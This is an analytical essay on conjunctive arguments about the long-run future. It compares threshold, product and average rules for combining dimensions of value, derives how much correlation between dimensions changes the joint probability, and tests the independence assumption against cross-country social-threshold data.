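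The odds also describe different kinds of uncertainty. Suppose Anna and Ben both see a 20% chance that a future society will gravely wrong its digital minds. Anna is sure the society will own them as property, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that this is wrong. Ben is sure that owning them is wrong, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that the society will allow it. Out of 1,000 possible futures, Ben expects about 200 to fail. Anna thinks either all of them fail or none do, because the moral question has the same answer in each. A philosophical argument might change Anna's estimate, whereas Ben would want to know about politics and law.

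Williams's odds are mostly like Anna's, though his list includes some factual mistakes, such as those about what harms children. The odds in the later model are more like Ben's, since they concern how well society performs. A forecast of the long-run future needs both kinds of odds. If there is a 70% chance that society will own digital minds and a 60% chance that owning them is gravely wrong, the chance that it will wrong them in this way is 42%. Multiplying the two chances assumes that people are no less likely to adopt the practice if it is wrong, so moral reflection does nothing to steer them away from it.

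Independence also means something different in each case. For Williams, it means that learning that one practice is acceptable shouldn't change anyone's confidence that the others are, while for Moorhouse and MacAskill, it means that a society's success on one challenge doesn't make success on another more or less likely. Evidence that countries with fair elections also tend to have humane prisons would count against independence in the later model, but for Williams's readers it would be very little evidence about whether imprisonment, abortion or meat-eating is wrong.

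## Minimum thresholds compared with products of graded factors

A threshold reduces each dimension to a pass or a fail, so a society that treats its digital minds barely well enough counts the same as one that treats them extremely well. MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggested product model preserves this difference by scoring each challenge. The two approaches are easy to confuse because both involve multiplying, but they can lead to very different conclusions about which futures are good and how likely those futures are.

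### Three ways to combine scores

Suppose each dimension gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is as good as that dimension could feasibly be. One future scores 0.9 on peace, 0.8 on freedom, 0.8 on knowledge, 0.7 on the distribution of power and 0.6 on the treatment of digital minds. Here are three rules for judging it overall:

- On the *threshold rule*, a future is acceptable only if every score is above a set minimum. With a minimum of 0.5 on each dimension, this future passes.
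- On the *product rule*, the value of a future is all its scores multiplied together, which here gives 0.24.
- On the *average rule*, the value of a future is the mean of its scores, which here is 0.76.

The threshold rule classifies a future as pass or fail, while the average and product rules assign it an amount of value. We can compare them by setting a cutoff for that amount. A mostly-great future captures most of the achievable value, so 0.5 is a natural cutoff. The example then passes under the threshold and average rules but falls well short under the product rule.

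When all three rules use a cutoff of 0.5, the product rule is the strictest. No score is above 1, so multiplying by another score can never raise the product, and the product can exceed 0.5 only if every score does. Any future that passes the product rule therefore also passes the other two, but many futures pass the other two and fail the product rule.

### What happens with random scores

To see how much stricter the product rule is, suppose five scores are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each has a 50% chance of being above 0.5, so the chance of clearing all five thresholds is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%.

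The expected product is also 3.1%, because the mean of a product of independent scores is the product of their means, and each mean is 0.5. The match is a coincidence, since with thresholds at 0.3 the chance of clearing them all would rise to 17% and the expected product would stay the same.

The chance that the product exceeds 0.5 is about 1 in 1,330. But the average exceeds 0.5 half the time, because replacing each score x with 1 − x gives an equally likely set of scores whose average is on the other side of 0.5.

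| Number of dimensions | Every score above 0.5 (same figure as the expected product) | Product above 0.5 | Average above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3.3% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.08% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1 in 266 million | 50% |

The figures for the product come from taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so the calculation uses −ln X for each score X to keep the values positive. The product exceeds 0.5 exactly when these values add up to less than ln 2, about 0.693.

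If a score X is uniform between 0 and 1, −ln X is greater than y when X is less than e⁻ʸ, which has probability e⁻ʸ. So −ln X has an exponential distribution with mean 1, as does the wait in minutes for the next phone call if calls arrive at random at an average of one a minute. The sum of n independent negative logarithms has the same distribution as the wait for the nth call. Five scores multiply to more than 0.5 when their negative logarithms add up to less than −ln 0.5, or about 0.693. The chance of this equals the chance that at least five calls arrive in the first 0.693 minutes.

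The standard formula for random arrivals, the Poisson distribution, gives the chance of fewer than n calls in that time. Subtracting it from 1 gives

P(product > 0.5) = 1 − ½ × [1 + ln 2 + (ln 2)²/2! + … + (ln 2)ⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!].

For two scores the bracket is 1.693, so the chance is 15%. The bracket is 1.933 for three scores (a 3.3% chance) and 1.9985 for five (0.08%). *On Risk-Sensitive Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2024) uses the same logarithm step to work out how a payoff is distributed when random returns compound over many rounds. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) derives the probability density of the product, (−ln x)ⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!, by a different method.

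With five factors, this density is concentrated near zero. Half of all futures have a product below 0.01, and a minority of better ones pull the mean up to 3.1%. But mostly-great futures are so rare that they contribute only 1.4% of the expected value. Treating the expected value of 3.1% as the chance of a mostly-great future would overstate that chance by a factor of about 40.

The average rule can also be demanding if the cutoff is high enough. The chance that five uniform scores average more than 0.8 is 1 in 120. With ten scores it falls to about 1 in 3,600, because high and low scores tend to cancel out, leaving the average near 0.5. One can therefore conclude that near-best futures are rare without multiplying the scores, provided the scores are independent and usually mediocre.

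### Evidence for one standard and the other

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody has evidence that societies are as likely to score 0.1 as 0.9 on any factor. If every score were certain to be 0.9, all five thresholds would be met and the product would be 0.59, which counts as mostly great. The uniform example still shows how much the standards can differ under the same assumptions about the world.

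The gap is probably wider in practice than in the table, because a minimum standard is usually much less than half of the best achievable level. Nussbaum's thresholds, for instance, are meant to be within a nation's reach. If a decent minimum is 0.1 on each of five uniform dimensions, the chance of meeting it on all five is 59%, while the chance that their product exceeds 0.5 is still 0.08%.

Even if we had strong evidence that future societies will be decent in every respect, a mostly-great future could therefore still be very unlikely. Suppose we knew that each of the five scores was equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Every future would then meet a minimum threshold of 0.5 on every factor, but the expected product would be only 0.75⁵, or 24%. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes this kind of future. If everyone pursues their own interests, the world could become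 staggeringly better than today's but still achieve only a fraction of what was possible, because a few crucial components are missing.

The reverse inference also fails, because a future can have a tiny product without containing anything terrible. An argument that mostly-great futures are rare therefore gives no reason to expect slavery or mass killing. Evidence of a particular serious failure, however, is relevant to both models. If a society is sure to score 0.2 on its treatment of digital minds, its product can't exceed 0.2, and it also fails any threshold above 0.2 for that factor.

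### Hard cases for premise 1

Under Premise 1, a future is acceptable only if it clears every threshold. The table shows how three extreme futures fare under each rule, with thresholds at 0.5.

| Future | Scores | Threshold rule | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just misses one threshold | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.49 | Fails | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Barely clears every threshold | 0.51 on all five | Passes | 0.03 | 0.51 |
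| Fails completely on one dimension | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | Fails | 0 | 0.80 |

The near miss is perfect in four respects and falls just short of the threshold in one. Under the product rule, it is worth 14 times as much as the mediocre future that barely passes, and its average is also much higher. Yet only the mediocre future meets the threshold rule.

Whether this is absurd depends on what lies just below the threshold. If a society just below it owns conscious beings as property, rejecting the near miss seems reasonable. But many thresholds have to be set somewhere along a continuous scale. In *Nussbaum*, a utilitarian critique of the capabilities theory, Stein (2009) reports that Nussbaum counts a nation as failing if it provides free education only to age twelve. A civilisation that fell short in this way but was superb in every other would have a real fault, but it's hard to believe it would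 be worse than one that barely met every threshold.

A defender of premise 1 could reply that "unacceptable" doesn't mean "worse". Someone might prefer to live in the near miss and still insist that some people in it are wronged. This reply is coherent, but it makes the argument's conclusion much less alarming. If an unacceptable future can be nearly perfect, we learn little about how bad most futures are likely to be by learning that they are unacceptable.

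### Why some failures might be fatal

Nussbaum thinks capabilities differ in kind, so she refuses to trade one against another and holds that a society has to secure each in its own way. A separate principle of hers is that the aim is to secure the capabilities of each person and never to use some people as means to the capabilities of others. She notes that many poor residents of the Indian state of Gujarat take pride in its economic development even though they have gained little from it, and on her view their pride doesn't settle what they are owed.

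Nussbaum also holds that people shouldn't be able to trade away certain things, even by their own choice. She imagines a government that gives every citizen a penny, which they can hand back to buy respectful treatment, and humiliates anyone who keeps it. She thinks this scheme is unacceptable, even though respect would cost almost nothing and everyone would have a choice. She adds that nearly everyone who uses the capabilities approach would also ban slavery, even if most people wanted it and the slaves had signed a contract.

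The principle about not using people fits the suffering digital minds well, because the peace and plenty in that society go to biological humans and don't compensate the minds that do the work. The principle fits less well if everyone in a society has equally little adventure and equally abundant friendship, because each person then receives both the loss and the compensation. A defender of premise 1 would have to rely on the difference in kind between the two goods, but someone can think that friendship and adventure are quite different and still reasonably accept less of one for more of the other.

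There is also a gap between Nussbaum's theory and premise 1. She offers an account of minimal justice for citizens, and she declines to assess a society's overall quality of life, even to compare it with another's. Her theory can support the claim that a future is unjust if it leaves people below a threshold, but it doesn't imply that such a future has little value, which is what many readers will take "unacceptable" to mean.

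### Why other goods might compensate

Stein thinks it is unacceptably extreme to give people below a threshold absolute priority over everyone above it. Some people could not live a life of normal length even if all the world's resources went towards keeping them alive. But another doctor or research project can nearly always help them slightly, or slightly raise the odds of a cure. Absolute priority would therefore require a society to keep spending on tiny gains, however much everyone else lost. Stein argues that Nussbaum could avoid this with a single threshold for everybody only by setting it "ridiculously low".

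A similar objection to this one about spending money applies to the threshold rule for judging futures. Under that rule, a society with scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.49 would become acceptable if it gave up almost half its score on each of the first four dimensions to gain 0.02 on the fifth.

Stein points out that every country, even the richest, has people below some threshold, which raises a further difficulty. If premise 1 requires every individual to clear every threshold, almost no large civilisation could be acceptable, however well it was run. In a population of ten billion, a one-in-a-billion chance of falling short still leaves about ten people below the line. Premise 1 is therefore a useful test of a society only if its thresholds apply to how the society treats people in general and allow for some individual shortfalls.

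One can reject absolute priority without adopting a plain average. Stein describes *prioritarianism*, the view that a gain matters more if it goes to someone worse off, but that a large enough gain to the better off can outweigh it. The product rule treats dimensions somewhat similarly. Raising a score from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the product, while raising one from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by an eighth. Gains on other dimensions can partly make up for a low score, but the product can never exceed the lowest score, and it is zero if any score is zero.

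Of the three rules, the product rule handles these hard cases best. Unlike the average rule, it gives a score of zero to a future that fails completely on an essential dimension, and its scores don't jump sharply between 0.49 and 0.51. But it can't be used to defend premise 1, because it has no sharp minimum. It also treats every dimension as essential, so a complete absence of play would make a future as worthless as universal slavery would.

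Philosophers haven't settled how to combine goods even within one person's life. *Multi‐Component Theories of Well‐being and Their Structure* (2012) considers theories on which a good life has several components. It argues that the mathematically simplest of them fails, and favours a more complicated one, the Discount/Inflation Theory. It would be surprising if a simple product or a list of minimums were exactly right for a whole civilisation.

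### Futures worse than nothing

Scores between 0 and 1 can't represent a future that is worse than nothing, as a critic of the *Better Futures* series objected. Under both the product and average rules, a universe full of suffering could score no lower than an empty one, though many people would prefer the empty one.

Moorhouse has explained that the series left such futures out to keep its focus. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* allows that preventing astronomical amounts of suffering might be the top priority, depending on a person's values and how much they think anyone can do about it.

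Limiting the scope in this way is reasonable, but the model's averages then apply only if negative futures are left out. Five uniform factors give an expected value of about 0.03. If there is also a 5% chance of a very bad future with a value of −1, the overall average becomes negative, at 0.95 × 0.031 − 0.05, or about −0.02.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* estimates the value of the future by multiplying the chance of survival by the expected value given survival. It assumes that this expected value is positive, so that raising the chance of survival is good. If the expected value were negative, the formula would imply that survival made things worse on average.

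Letting the factors go negative doesn't solve the problem. Two negative scores multiply to a positive one, so a society that tortured animals and enslaved digital minds could score higher than a society that did only one of these. A better fix is to let only one factor, such as average quality of life, go negative, and multiply it by the size of the civilisation. Expansion into space would then make a good civilisation better and a bad one worse, whereas in the original model increasing any factor always helps.

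Another option is to subtract the total bads from the total goods. *Convergence and Compromise* considers a future in which some groups threaten to do things that others find terrible, and carry out enough of these threats to use up a small but meaningful share of resources. How good that future would be depends on how the correct moral view combines goods and bads.

Suppose goods can add at most 1 to the value of the future and bads can subtract at most 1. In a civilisation that spans galaxies, if 99% of resources produce goods and 1% produce bads, the goods might far exceed the upper limit while the bads still reach the lower one. If a view totals goods and bads separately, this future is worth 0, even though nearly all of it is wonderful. If the view weighs them against each other before applying any limit, and doesn't give bads much extra weight, the surplus of goods is so large that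 Forethought thinks a mostly-great future is likely. If the view totals them separately and sets no limit on how much bads can subtract, the future would probably be worse than extinction.

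## The assumption that dimensions are independent

Suppose half of all possible futures clear the threshold for peace and half clear the threshold for freedom. Half of all futures clear both thresholds if the peaceful futures are also the free ones, and none do if the peaceful futures are the unfree ones. The separate probabilities are the same in both cases, so they don't determine the joint probability. Premise 2 adds the assumption that the two results are independent, which makes the joint probability a quarter.

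Premise 2 matters much more when there are more dimensions. If there are ten, each with a 50% chance of passing, the chance of clearing every threshold could be anything from 0 to 50%, and it is about 0.1% if the dimensions are independent.

### Limits that hold under any dependence

Two limits from the earlier calculations don't need independence: P can't exceed the smallest pass probability, and the chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate failure chances. Together they give

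p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P ≤ the smallest p.

Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet. If the expression on the left is negative, the lower limit is simply zero.

The joint probability of 46% for Williams's 15 propositions, each held with 95% confidence, assumes that they are independent. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 25% to 95%. Among 100 equally likely possibilities, each proposition is false in five. If these sets of five never overlap, they cover 75 possibilities, and all 15 propositions are true in the other 25. If the sets are identical, all 15 propositions are true in 95.

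The figure reaches its lower limit of 25% only if every error excludes every other. This supports Williams's remark that mutually exclusive errors make a catastrophe more likely than independent ones do. But it's hard to see why a mistake about prisons would rule out a mistake about animals. If only opposite errors on the same issue exclude each other, the figure is barely different from the one for independent errors, as the earlier calculation with seven pairs showed.

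The next table gives the limits for several lists.

| Dimensions and pass probability | Lowest possible P | P if independent | Highest possible P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 at 0.95 | 25% | 46% | 95% |
| 50 at 0.99 | 50% | 61% | 99% |
| 10 at 0.9 | 0 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 at 0.9 | 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 10 at 0.5 | 0 | 0.1% | 50% |

When assuming independence gives a tiny P, as in the last two rows, that value is close to the lowest P possible. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence for fifty dimensions, each with probability 0.9, can overestimate P by at most half a percentage point but can underestimate it by almost 90 points. With few dimensions and a high probability for each, the error can be large in either direction.

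Every pair of dimensions can be independent even when the dimensions are not all independent together. Suppose peace and freedom are independent, each with a pass probability of 0.5, and a future passes on equality exactly when its results on peace and freedom match. Any two of the three dimensions are then independent, yet a quarter of futures pass on all three, rather than the eighth expected if all three were independent together. If a future instead passes on equality only when the other two results differ, any two dimensions are still independent, but no future passes on all three. So even accurate correlations between pairs don't determine P.

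### Three models of positive dependence

Dimensions are positively dependent if success on some makes success on others more likely. How much this raises P varies with the form of dependence. In all three models below, each dimension has a 0.5 probability of passing, so if the dimensions were independent, the chance of clearing all ten thresholds would be 1 in 1,024.

In the first model, the future falls under one of two equally likely regimes. Under the good regime, perhaps because wise people hold power, it has a 95% chance of passing on each dimension. Under the bad regime it has a 5% chance. Within each regime the dimensions are independent, so

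P = ½ × 0.95ⁿ + ½ × 0.05ⁿ.

For ten dimensions, the first term is 29.9% and the second is negligible, so P is about 30%, roughly 300 times as high as under independence.

The second model has one pass probability, q, that applies to every dimension. Nobody knows what q is, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For a given q, the chance of passing on all n dimensions is qⁿ, and averaging this over the possible values of q gives

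P = ∫₀¹ qⁿ dq = 1/(n + 1).

With ten dimensions, P is 1/11, or 9.1%.

The third model draws each dimension's score from a normal distribution, or bell curve. The thresholds are at the median, and any two scores have a correlation of 0.5. One way to produce such scores is to draw n + 1 independent numbers from the same bell curve. The first n numbers represent how well prepared a society is on each dimension, and the last represents how difficult the times are. Each score is the society's preparation on that dimension minus the difficulty, and the society passes on that dimension if the score is above zero. The correlation is 0.5 because the shared difficulty accounts for half the variance of each score.

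The society passes on everything only if the difficulty is the lowest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is again 1/(n + 1). *Absorption Probabilities for Gaussian Polytopes, and Regular Spherical Simplices* (Kabluchko and Zaporozhets, 2017) gives a version of this proof. The Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli already knew the result in the nineteenth century.

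The second and third models agree because a society's chance of passing on each dimension has the same distribution in both. For any given difficulty, that chance is the share of the bell curve above the difficulty, and it is the same for every dimension. The difficulty is equally likely to fall at any percentile, so the chance is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, just like q.

| Number of dimensions | Independent | Two regimes | Shared unknown q, or scores with correlation 0.5 |
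|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 45% | 33% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 39% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 30% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 18% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ | 0.3% | 1.0% |

### Why the decline is no longer geometric

If the dimensions are independent, each new one multiplies P by the same factor, here 0.5. With a shared unknown q, the factors in the chain rule are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, up to n/(n + 1), and their product is 1/(n + 1). The factors rise because each pass is evidence that q is high. A future that has passed on nine dimensions has a 10/11 chance of passing on the tenth. Pierre-Simon Laplace used the same reasoning to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow from how often it had risen before.

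So each extra dimension reduces P by a smaller proportion than the one before. Cutting P from 1/11 to 1/22 takes eleven more dimensions, whereas one more would halve it if the dimensions were independent.

In the two-regime model, the first pass raises the chance of being in the good regime from 50% to 95%, and the chance of passing on the second dimension from 50% to 90.5%. After a few passes, nearly all the remaining futures are under the good regime, so P declines geometrically again, but at the good regime's rate of about 5% per dimension. From about 70 dimensions onwards, P is lower than in the other two models, where q can be as close to 1 as you like.

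A common cause therefore can't make success on every dimension of a very long list likely if even the best conditions leave a clear chance of failure on each one. A defender of the conjunctive argument could use this point to answer the charge that it ignores common causes, but they would need to argue that even a wise and well-governed society would have, say, a one in twenty chance of failing on each of a hundred dimensions. That is a much stronger claim than premise 4 makes about an average society.

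How fast P falls also depends on the strength of the correlation. *Orthant Probabilities and the Attainment of Maxima on a Vertex* (Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo, 2020) extends the third model to any positive correlation ρ that is the same for every pair of scores, and finds that for long lists P is roughly proportional to n^(1 − 1/ρ), apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of dimensions in a long list therefore divides P by about 2 if the correlation is 0.5 and by about 16 if it is 0.2. Under independence, going from 50 dimensions to 100 would divide P by about 10¹⁵.

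For ten dimensions, numerical calculation gives a P of about 1.8% with a correlation of 0.2, 9.1% with 0.5 and 23% with 0.8. Even the weakest of these correlations makes P nearly 19 times as high as it would be under independence. Ordinary levels of correlation are therefore enough to discredit the product formula, though an acceptable future would still be unlikely.

### When uncertainty about the odds raises P

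The second model can represent a forecaster's ignorance instead of a force in the world. Of the two forecasters discussed earlier, one gave each of fifty independent dimensions a pass probability of 0.9 and the other gave 0.95, so their joint probabilities were 0.5% and 7.7%. A reader who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should average those two results, which gives 4.1%. Averaging the pass probabilities first gives 0.925, and raising that to the power 50 gives only 2.0%.

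The higher figure is right only because the uncertainty is shared. If the more hopeful forecaster is right about one dimension, they are right about all fifty. Suppose instead that the reader thinks a separate coin toss for each dimension settles whether the true figure is 0.9 or 0.95. The reader's chance of a pass is then 0.925 on every dimension, learning about one dimension gives no information about another, and P is back to 2.0%.

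If the uncertainty about the odds is independent across dimensions, the expected value of P is the product of the average odds, however wide the uncertainty is. Under that condition, the possibility that P is much higher than the product does not raise its expected value, so it does not answer the conjunctive argument.

Nuclear engineers face the same problem when they estimate the chance that several backup parts will fail together. *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute in the United States, calls it state-of-knowledge correlation. Engineers typically estimate the failure rate of one pump from the records of all similar pumps, so an error in the records affects every pump in the calculation. Suppose the true chance of failure is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. An engineer who uses the average,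 5%, will calculate a 0.25% chance that two pumps both fail. The correct figure is 0.41%, the average of 0.01% (if the true chance is 1%) and 0.81% (if it is 9%).

In a presentation on estimating such risks, Deng (2018) notes that using average values gives approximately the right mean when the model omits this correlation. The same algebra applies to the conjunctive argument, although it concerns joint success rather than the joint failure that engineers worry about.

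The effect grows with the number of parts that have to fail together. EPRI calculated when it would change a plant's total estimated risk by 10%, given a fairly modest uncertainty about the failure rates. Accidents that require two related parts to fail would have to make up about 18% of the total risk, while for accidents that require three, about 3% is enough. In several models of whole plants, the overall effect was under 10%, partly because many accidents don't involve related parts. The conjunctive argument doesn't dilute the effect in this way, because every dimension is in the same product and a shared error in the odds affects all n factors at once.

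Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, distinguishes state-of-knowledge correlation (SOKC) from common-cause failure. A flood that disables two pumps is a common cause. Two pumps in different buildings may have no physical effect on each other, but an engineer who learns that one is less reliable than their shared records suggest should trust the other less.

The same distinction applies to possible futures. Who holds power is a common cause, whereas a forecaster's general opinion of how well societies handle hard moral problems is a shared uncertainty, even if the dimensions never influence one another. A doubt about whether a particular technology will work, or about how much play matters, may be relevant to only one dimension, in which case it gives no reason to raise P above the product.

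A joint probability based on shared uncertainty can also mislead. In the second model with ten dimensions, 69% of P comes from the tenth of cases in which q is above 0.9. In half the cases q is below 0.5, and the chance of an acceptable future is then less than 0.1%. A forecaster who accepts this model and reports a 9.1% chance should believe the outlook is probably almost hopeless, with a small chance that it's fairly good.

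### Reasons for dimensions to rise and fall together

Independence would be surprising, because the same people, laws and resources affect nearly every dimension of a society. Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* discusses several forces that could improve or damage many dimensions at once, although statistical dependence isn't its main subject.

Wisdom is one factor that could link the dimensions. Much moral disagreement may come from factual mistakes, or from errors in reasoning that people would admit if shown them. Advanced AI advisers could correct both, which would improve decisions about prisons, animals and digital minds. But people might only ask their advisers how to get what they already want. The essay compares them to politicians, who choose advisers with much the same worldview and don't ask them whether that worldview is wrong. Such a society could make mistakes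 on many dimensions for the same underlying reason.

Greater wealth could also improve several dimensions at once. Most people have both selfish and altruistic desires, and the selfish ones tend to be easier to satisfy. As people become much richer, they might therefore spend a larger share of their money on helping others, including the poor, future generations and digital minds. Forethought finds this only partly convincing. It estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6%. Some selfish desires, such as a wish to own more galaxies than a rival, may also have no limit.

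Institutions that let people make and enforce agreements could have a similarly broad effect. If most people cared little about digital minds but could cheaply improve those minds' lives, a minority who cared a lot could pay them to do so. The same institutions would help any group that cared strongly about a dimension the majority neglected. In the essay's largest example, people with common-sense values and a smaller group of utilitarians both get nearly everything they want, because the first group turns the Milky Way into its utopia while the second settles all the other galaxies within reach.

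People can sometimes satisfy two views with the same resources. A group that values only bliss and a group that mainly values wisdom might agree to create a society of beings who are blissful and wise. Forethought calls this a hybrid good. Hybrid goods are a direct reason to expect positive dependence between two dimensions, since the same decision produces success on both.

Common causes can also make dimensions fail together. If a few people control the future, it's less likely that any of them holds the correct moral view, and nobody outside the group has much to bargain with. A society might make irreversible decisions early, before its people have had time to find and correct their mistakes. Either could spoil the treatment of digital minds, the distribution of power and the use of space at once.

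### Reasons for dimensions to work against each other

Competition for resources has the opposite effect. Suppose a society needs one unit of resources to clear each of ten thresholds and has only five units, which it assigns at random. Each dimension has a pass probability of 0.5, as in the earlier models, but P is zero because the society can clear at most five thresholds.

This kind of conflict could be hard to detect in data, because even a weak opposition between every pair of dimensions can make success on all of them impossible. In the example, the society has a 22% chance of passing on any two given dimensions, only slightly below the 25% that independence would give, and the correlation between the two results is −1/9. Kabluchko and Zaporozhets prove a similar result for normally distributed scores. If all pairs of ten scores have the same correlation, it can't be lower than −1/9,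 and at that limit the chance that every score is above its median is zero.

One serious conflict between two dimensions can have nearly as much effect. If only 10% of futures clear both thresholds, P can't exceed 10%, even if the other dimensions always succeed together.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect people's values to conflict directly, in addition to competing for resources. In its example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob each probably have more to gain from bargaining with Claudia than with each other, even though they may seem to have more in common, because no act of worship can serve both gods. Bargaining also helps less when each side always wants more resources and has its own very specific idea of how best to use them.

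Technology could make such conflicts worse. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks satisfying desires is what matters can agree today that better health is good. But if they could each design an ideal life, they might choose very different ones. The most pleasurable life might be undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any desires left to satisfy. Eventually, a choice that leads to a near-best future on one view could rule out a near-best future on the other.

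Threats create another conflict. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. When power is spread across many groups, they have more chances to trade, but more of them may also be able to make threats. A society could therefore do badly on the prevention of suffering partly because it does well on the distribution of power.

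These conflicts are most serious when the thresholds are close to the best achievable level. Health, wealth and reliable contracts help with almost any modest goal, so positive dependence is quite plausible if each threshold is a decent minimum. A society that wants the best possible result on every dimension is more likely to have conflicting goals. Two people could disagree about whether the dimensions help or hinder one another because they have different thresholds in mind. Similarly, evidence that today's richer countries do well in many respects wouldn't show that near-best achievements tend to occur together.

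### The chance of failing on everything

Positive dependence changes how widely futures spread around the average number of thresholds cleared, but not the average itself. With ten dimensions at 0.5, that average is five in all the models above.

If the dimensions are independent, 89% of futures clear between three and seven thresholds. In the second and third models, a future is equally likely to clear any number of thresholds from zero to ten. In the two-regime model, 91% of futures clear at most one threshold or at least nine. In each model, a future is as likely to fail on all ten as to pass on all ten. The chance of each is 0.1% under independence, 9.1% in the second and third models, and 30% in the two-regime model.

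Whether this exchange is good depends on how bad the failures are. If every unacceptable future were equally bad, positive dependence would be an improvement, because it makes acceptable futures more common. Under the average rule from the previous section, it would not change the expected value. If a future that fails in every respect is far worse than ten futures that each fail in one, positive dependence could do more harm than good. MacAskill's suggestion of making the factors more correlated would then need a separate argument for each way of doing it.

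If Williams's propositions give 15 possible catastrophes, each with a 5% chance, the expected number is 0.75 regardless of how the errors are correlated. If the errors are mutually exclusive, there is a 75% chance of exactly one catastrophe. If they always occur together, there is a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of all 15. The second case looks much better if we consider only whether a catastrophe is under way. But a society that is wrong about everything may have few people left who could notice, and its mistakes could last much longer than a single error in an otherwise wise society.

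## Evidence on whether goods and failures come together

Nobody can directly measure how closely the dimensions of value are linked across possible futures, but researchers have scored countries on many social standards and tested AI models on many behaviours and tasks. Their results show whether successes and failures occur together in these cases, and how wrong the product formula would have been.

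### Countries and eleven social thresholds

In *A good life for all within planetary boundaries* (2018), O'Neill, Fanning and colleagues scored about 150 countries on eleven social indicators, mostly with 2011 data. For each indicator, they chose a threshold they judged consistent with a good life. They relied on a theory that human needs can't substitute for one another, so their standard is conjunctive. *The Social Shortfall and Ecological Overshoot of Nations* (2022), by Fanning, O'Neill and colleagues, extended the work to 1992–2015 and changed a few thresholds.

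| Indicator | Threshold | Countries above it, 2011 | Countries above it, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 6.5 out of 10 | 25% | 21% |
| Life expectancy | 65 healthy years (2011), 74 years in total (2015) | 40% | 47% |
| Nutrition | 2,700 kilocalories per person per day | 59% | 64% |
| Sanitation | 95% of people have access | 37% | 35% |
| Income | 95% of people above $1.90 a day (2011) or $5.50 a day (2015) | 68% | 33% |
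| Electricity | 95% of people have access | 59% | 60% |
| Secondary education | 95% enrolment | 37% | 42% |
| Social support | 90% of people have someone to depend on | 26% | 28% |
| Democratic quality | About the US or UK level (2011), 7 out of 10 (2015) | 18% | 28% |
| Equality | Gini index of 0.30 | 16% | 15% |
| Employment | 94% of the labour force | 38% | 49% |
| Product of all eleven rates | | 0.0009% | 0.0011% |

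If the thresholds were independent, the share of countries meeting all eleven in 2011 would have been

0.25 × 0.40 × 0.59 × 0.37 × 0.68 × 0.59 × 0.37 × 0.26 × 0.18 × 0.16 × 0.38 = 0.0000092,

or about 1 in 108,000. In fact three countries met them all: Austria, Germany and the Netherlands. O'Neill and colleagues had nearly complete data for 109 countries, so about 2.8% passed on everything, roughly 3,000 times the share that independence predicts.

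The comparison is a little rough because each pass rate comes from a different set of between 106 and 151 countries, but that can't explain so large a gap. Independent thresholds would produce a figure of 2.8% only if the geometric mean of the pass rates were 72%, and it is 35%.

Failures cluster too. Thirty-five countries met at most one threshold, whereas about three would be expected to if the thresholds were independent. However closely the thresholds were linked, at most about 16% of countries could meet all eleven, because only 16% meet the equality threshold. The product formula is therefore right that very few countries meet them all, but partly for the wrong reason, since it assumes the thresholds are independent.

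Fanning and colleagues provide only half of the same comparison for 2015. They report that the average country met about four of the ten thresholds they could track over the whole period, but not how many countries met all ten. Anyone could count these using the country data from both studies, which is available on the University of Leeds' *A Good Life For All Within Planetary Boundaries* website.

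Wealth is the obvious common cause. In *Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries monitors a world out of balance*, Fanning and Raworth (2025) count people instead of countries, using 21 social indicators. The median share of people below the minimum standard is 60% in the poorest 40% of countries, 29% in the middle 40%, and 6.6% in the richest 20%. The poorest group does worst on every indicator except perceived corruption, which is worst in the middle group, and homicide, which is worst in the richest group, mainly because of the United States.

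These figures compare countries at a single time. Over time, some indicators have improved while others have worsened. Between 1992 and 2015, the share of countries above the threshold rose from 18% to 47% for life expectancy and from 16% to 42% for secondary education, but fell from 21% to 15% for equality. According to Fanning and Raworth, the median share of humanity in shortfall fell from 47% to 35% between 2000 and 2022, while the share living under autocratic governments rose from 46% to 71%. So even if rich countries do well on most indicators, getting richer may not improve all of them.

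### When one kind of success works against another

O'Neill and colleagues also gave each country a per-person share of seven environmental limits, such as those on carbon emissions, fertiliser and water. Sixteen countries stayed within all seven. If staying within each limit were independent of staying within the others, about one country in 200 would have done so. Some of this clustering comes from double counting, since three of the seven indicators include fossil fuels.

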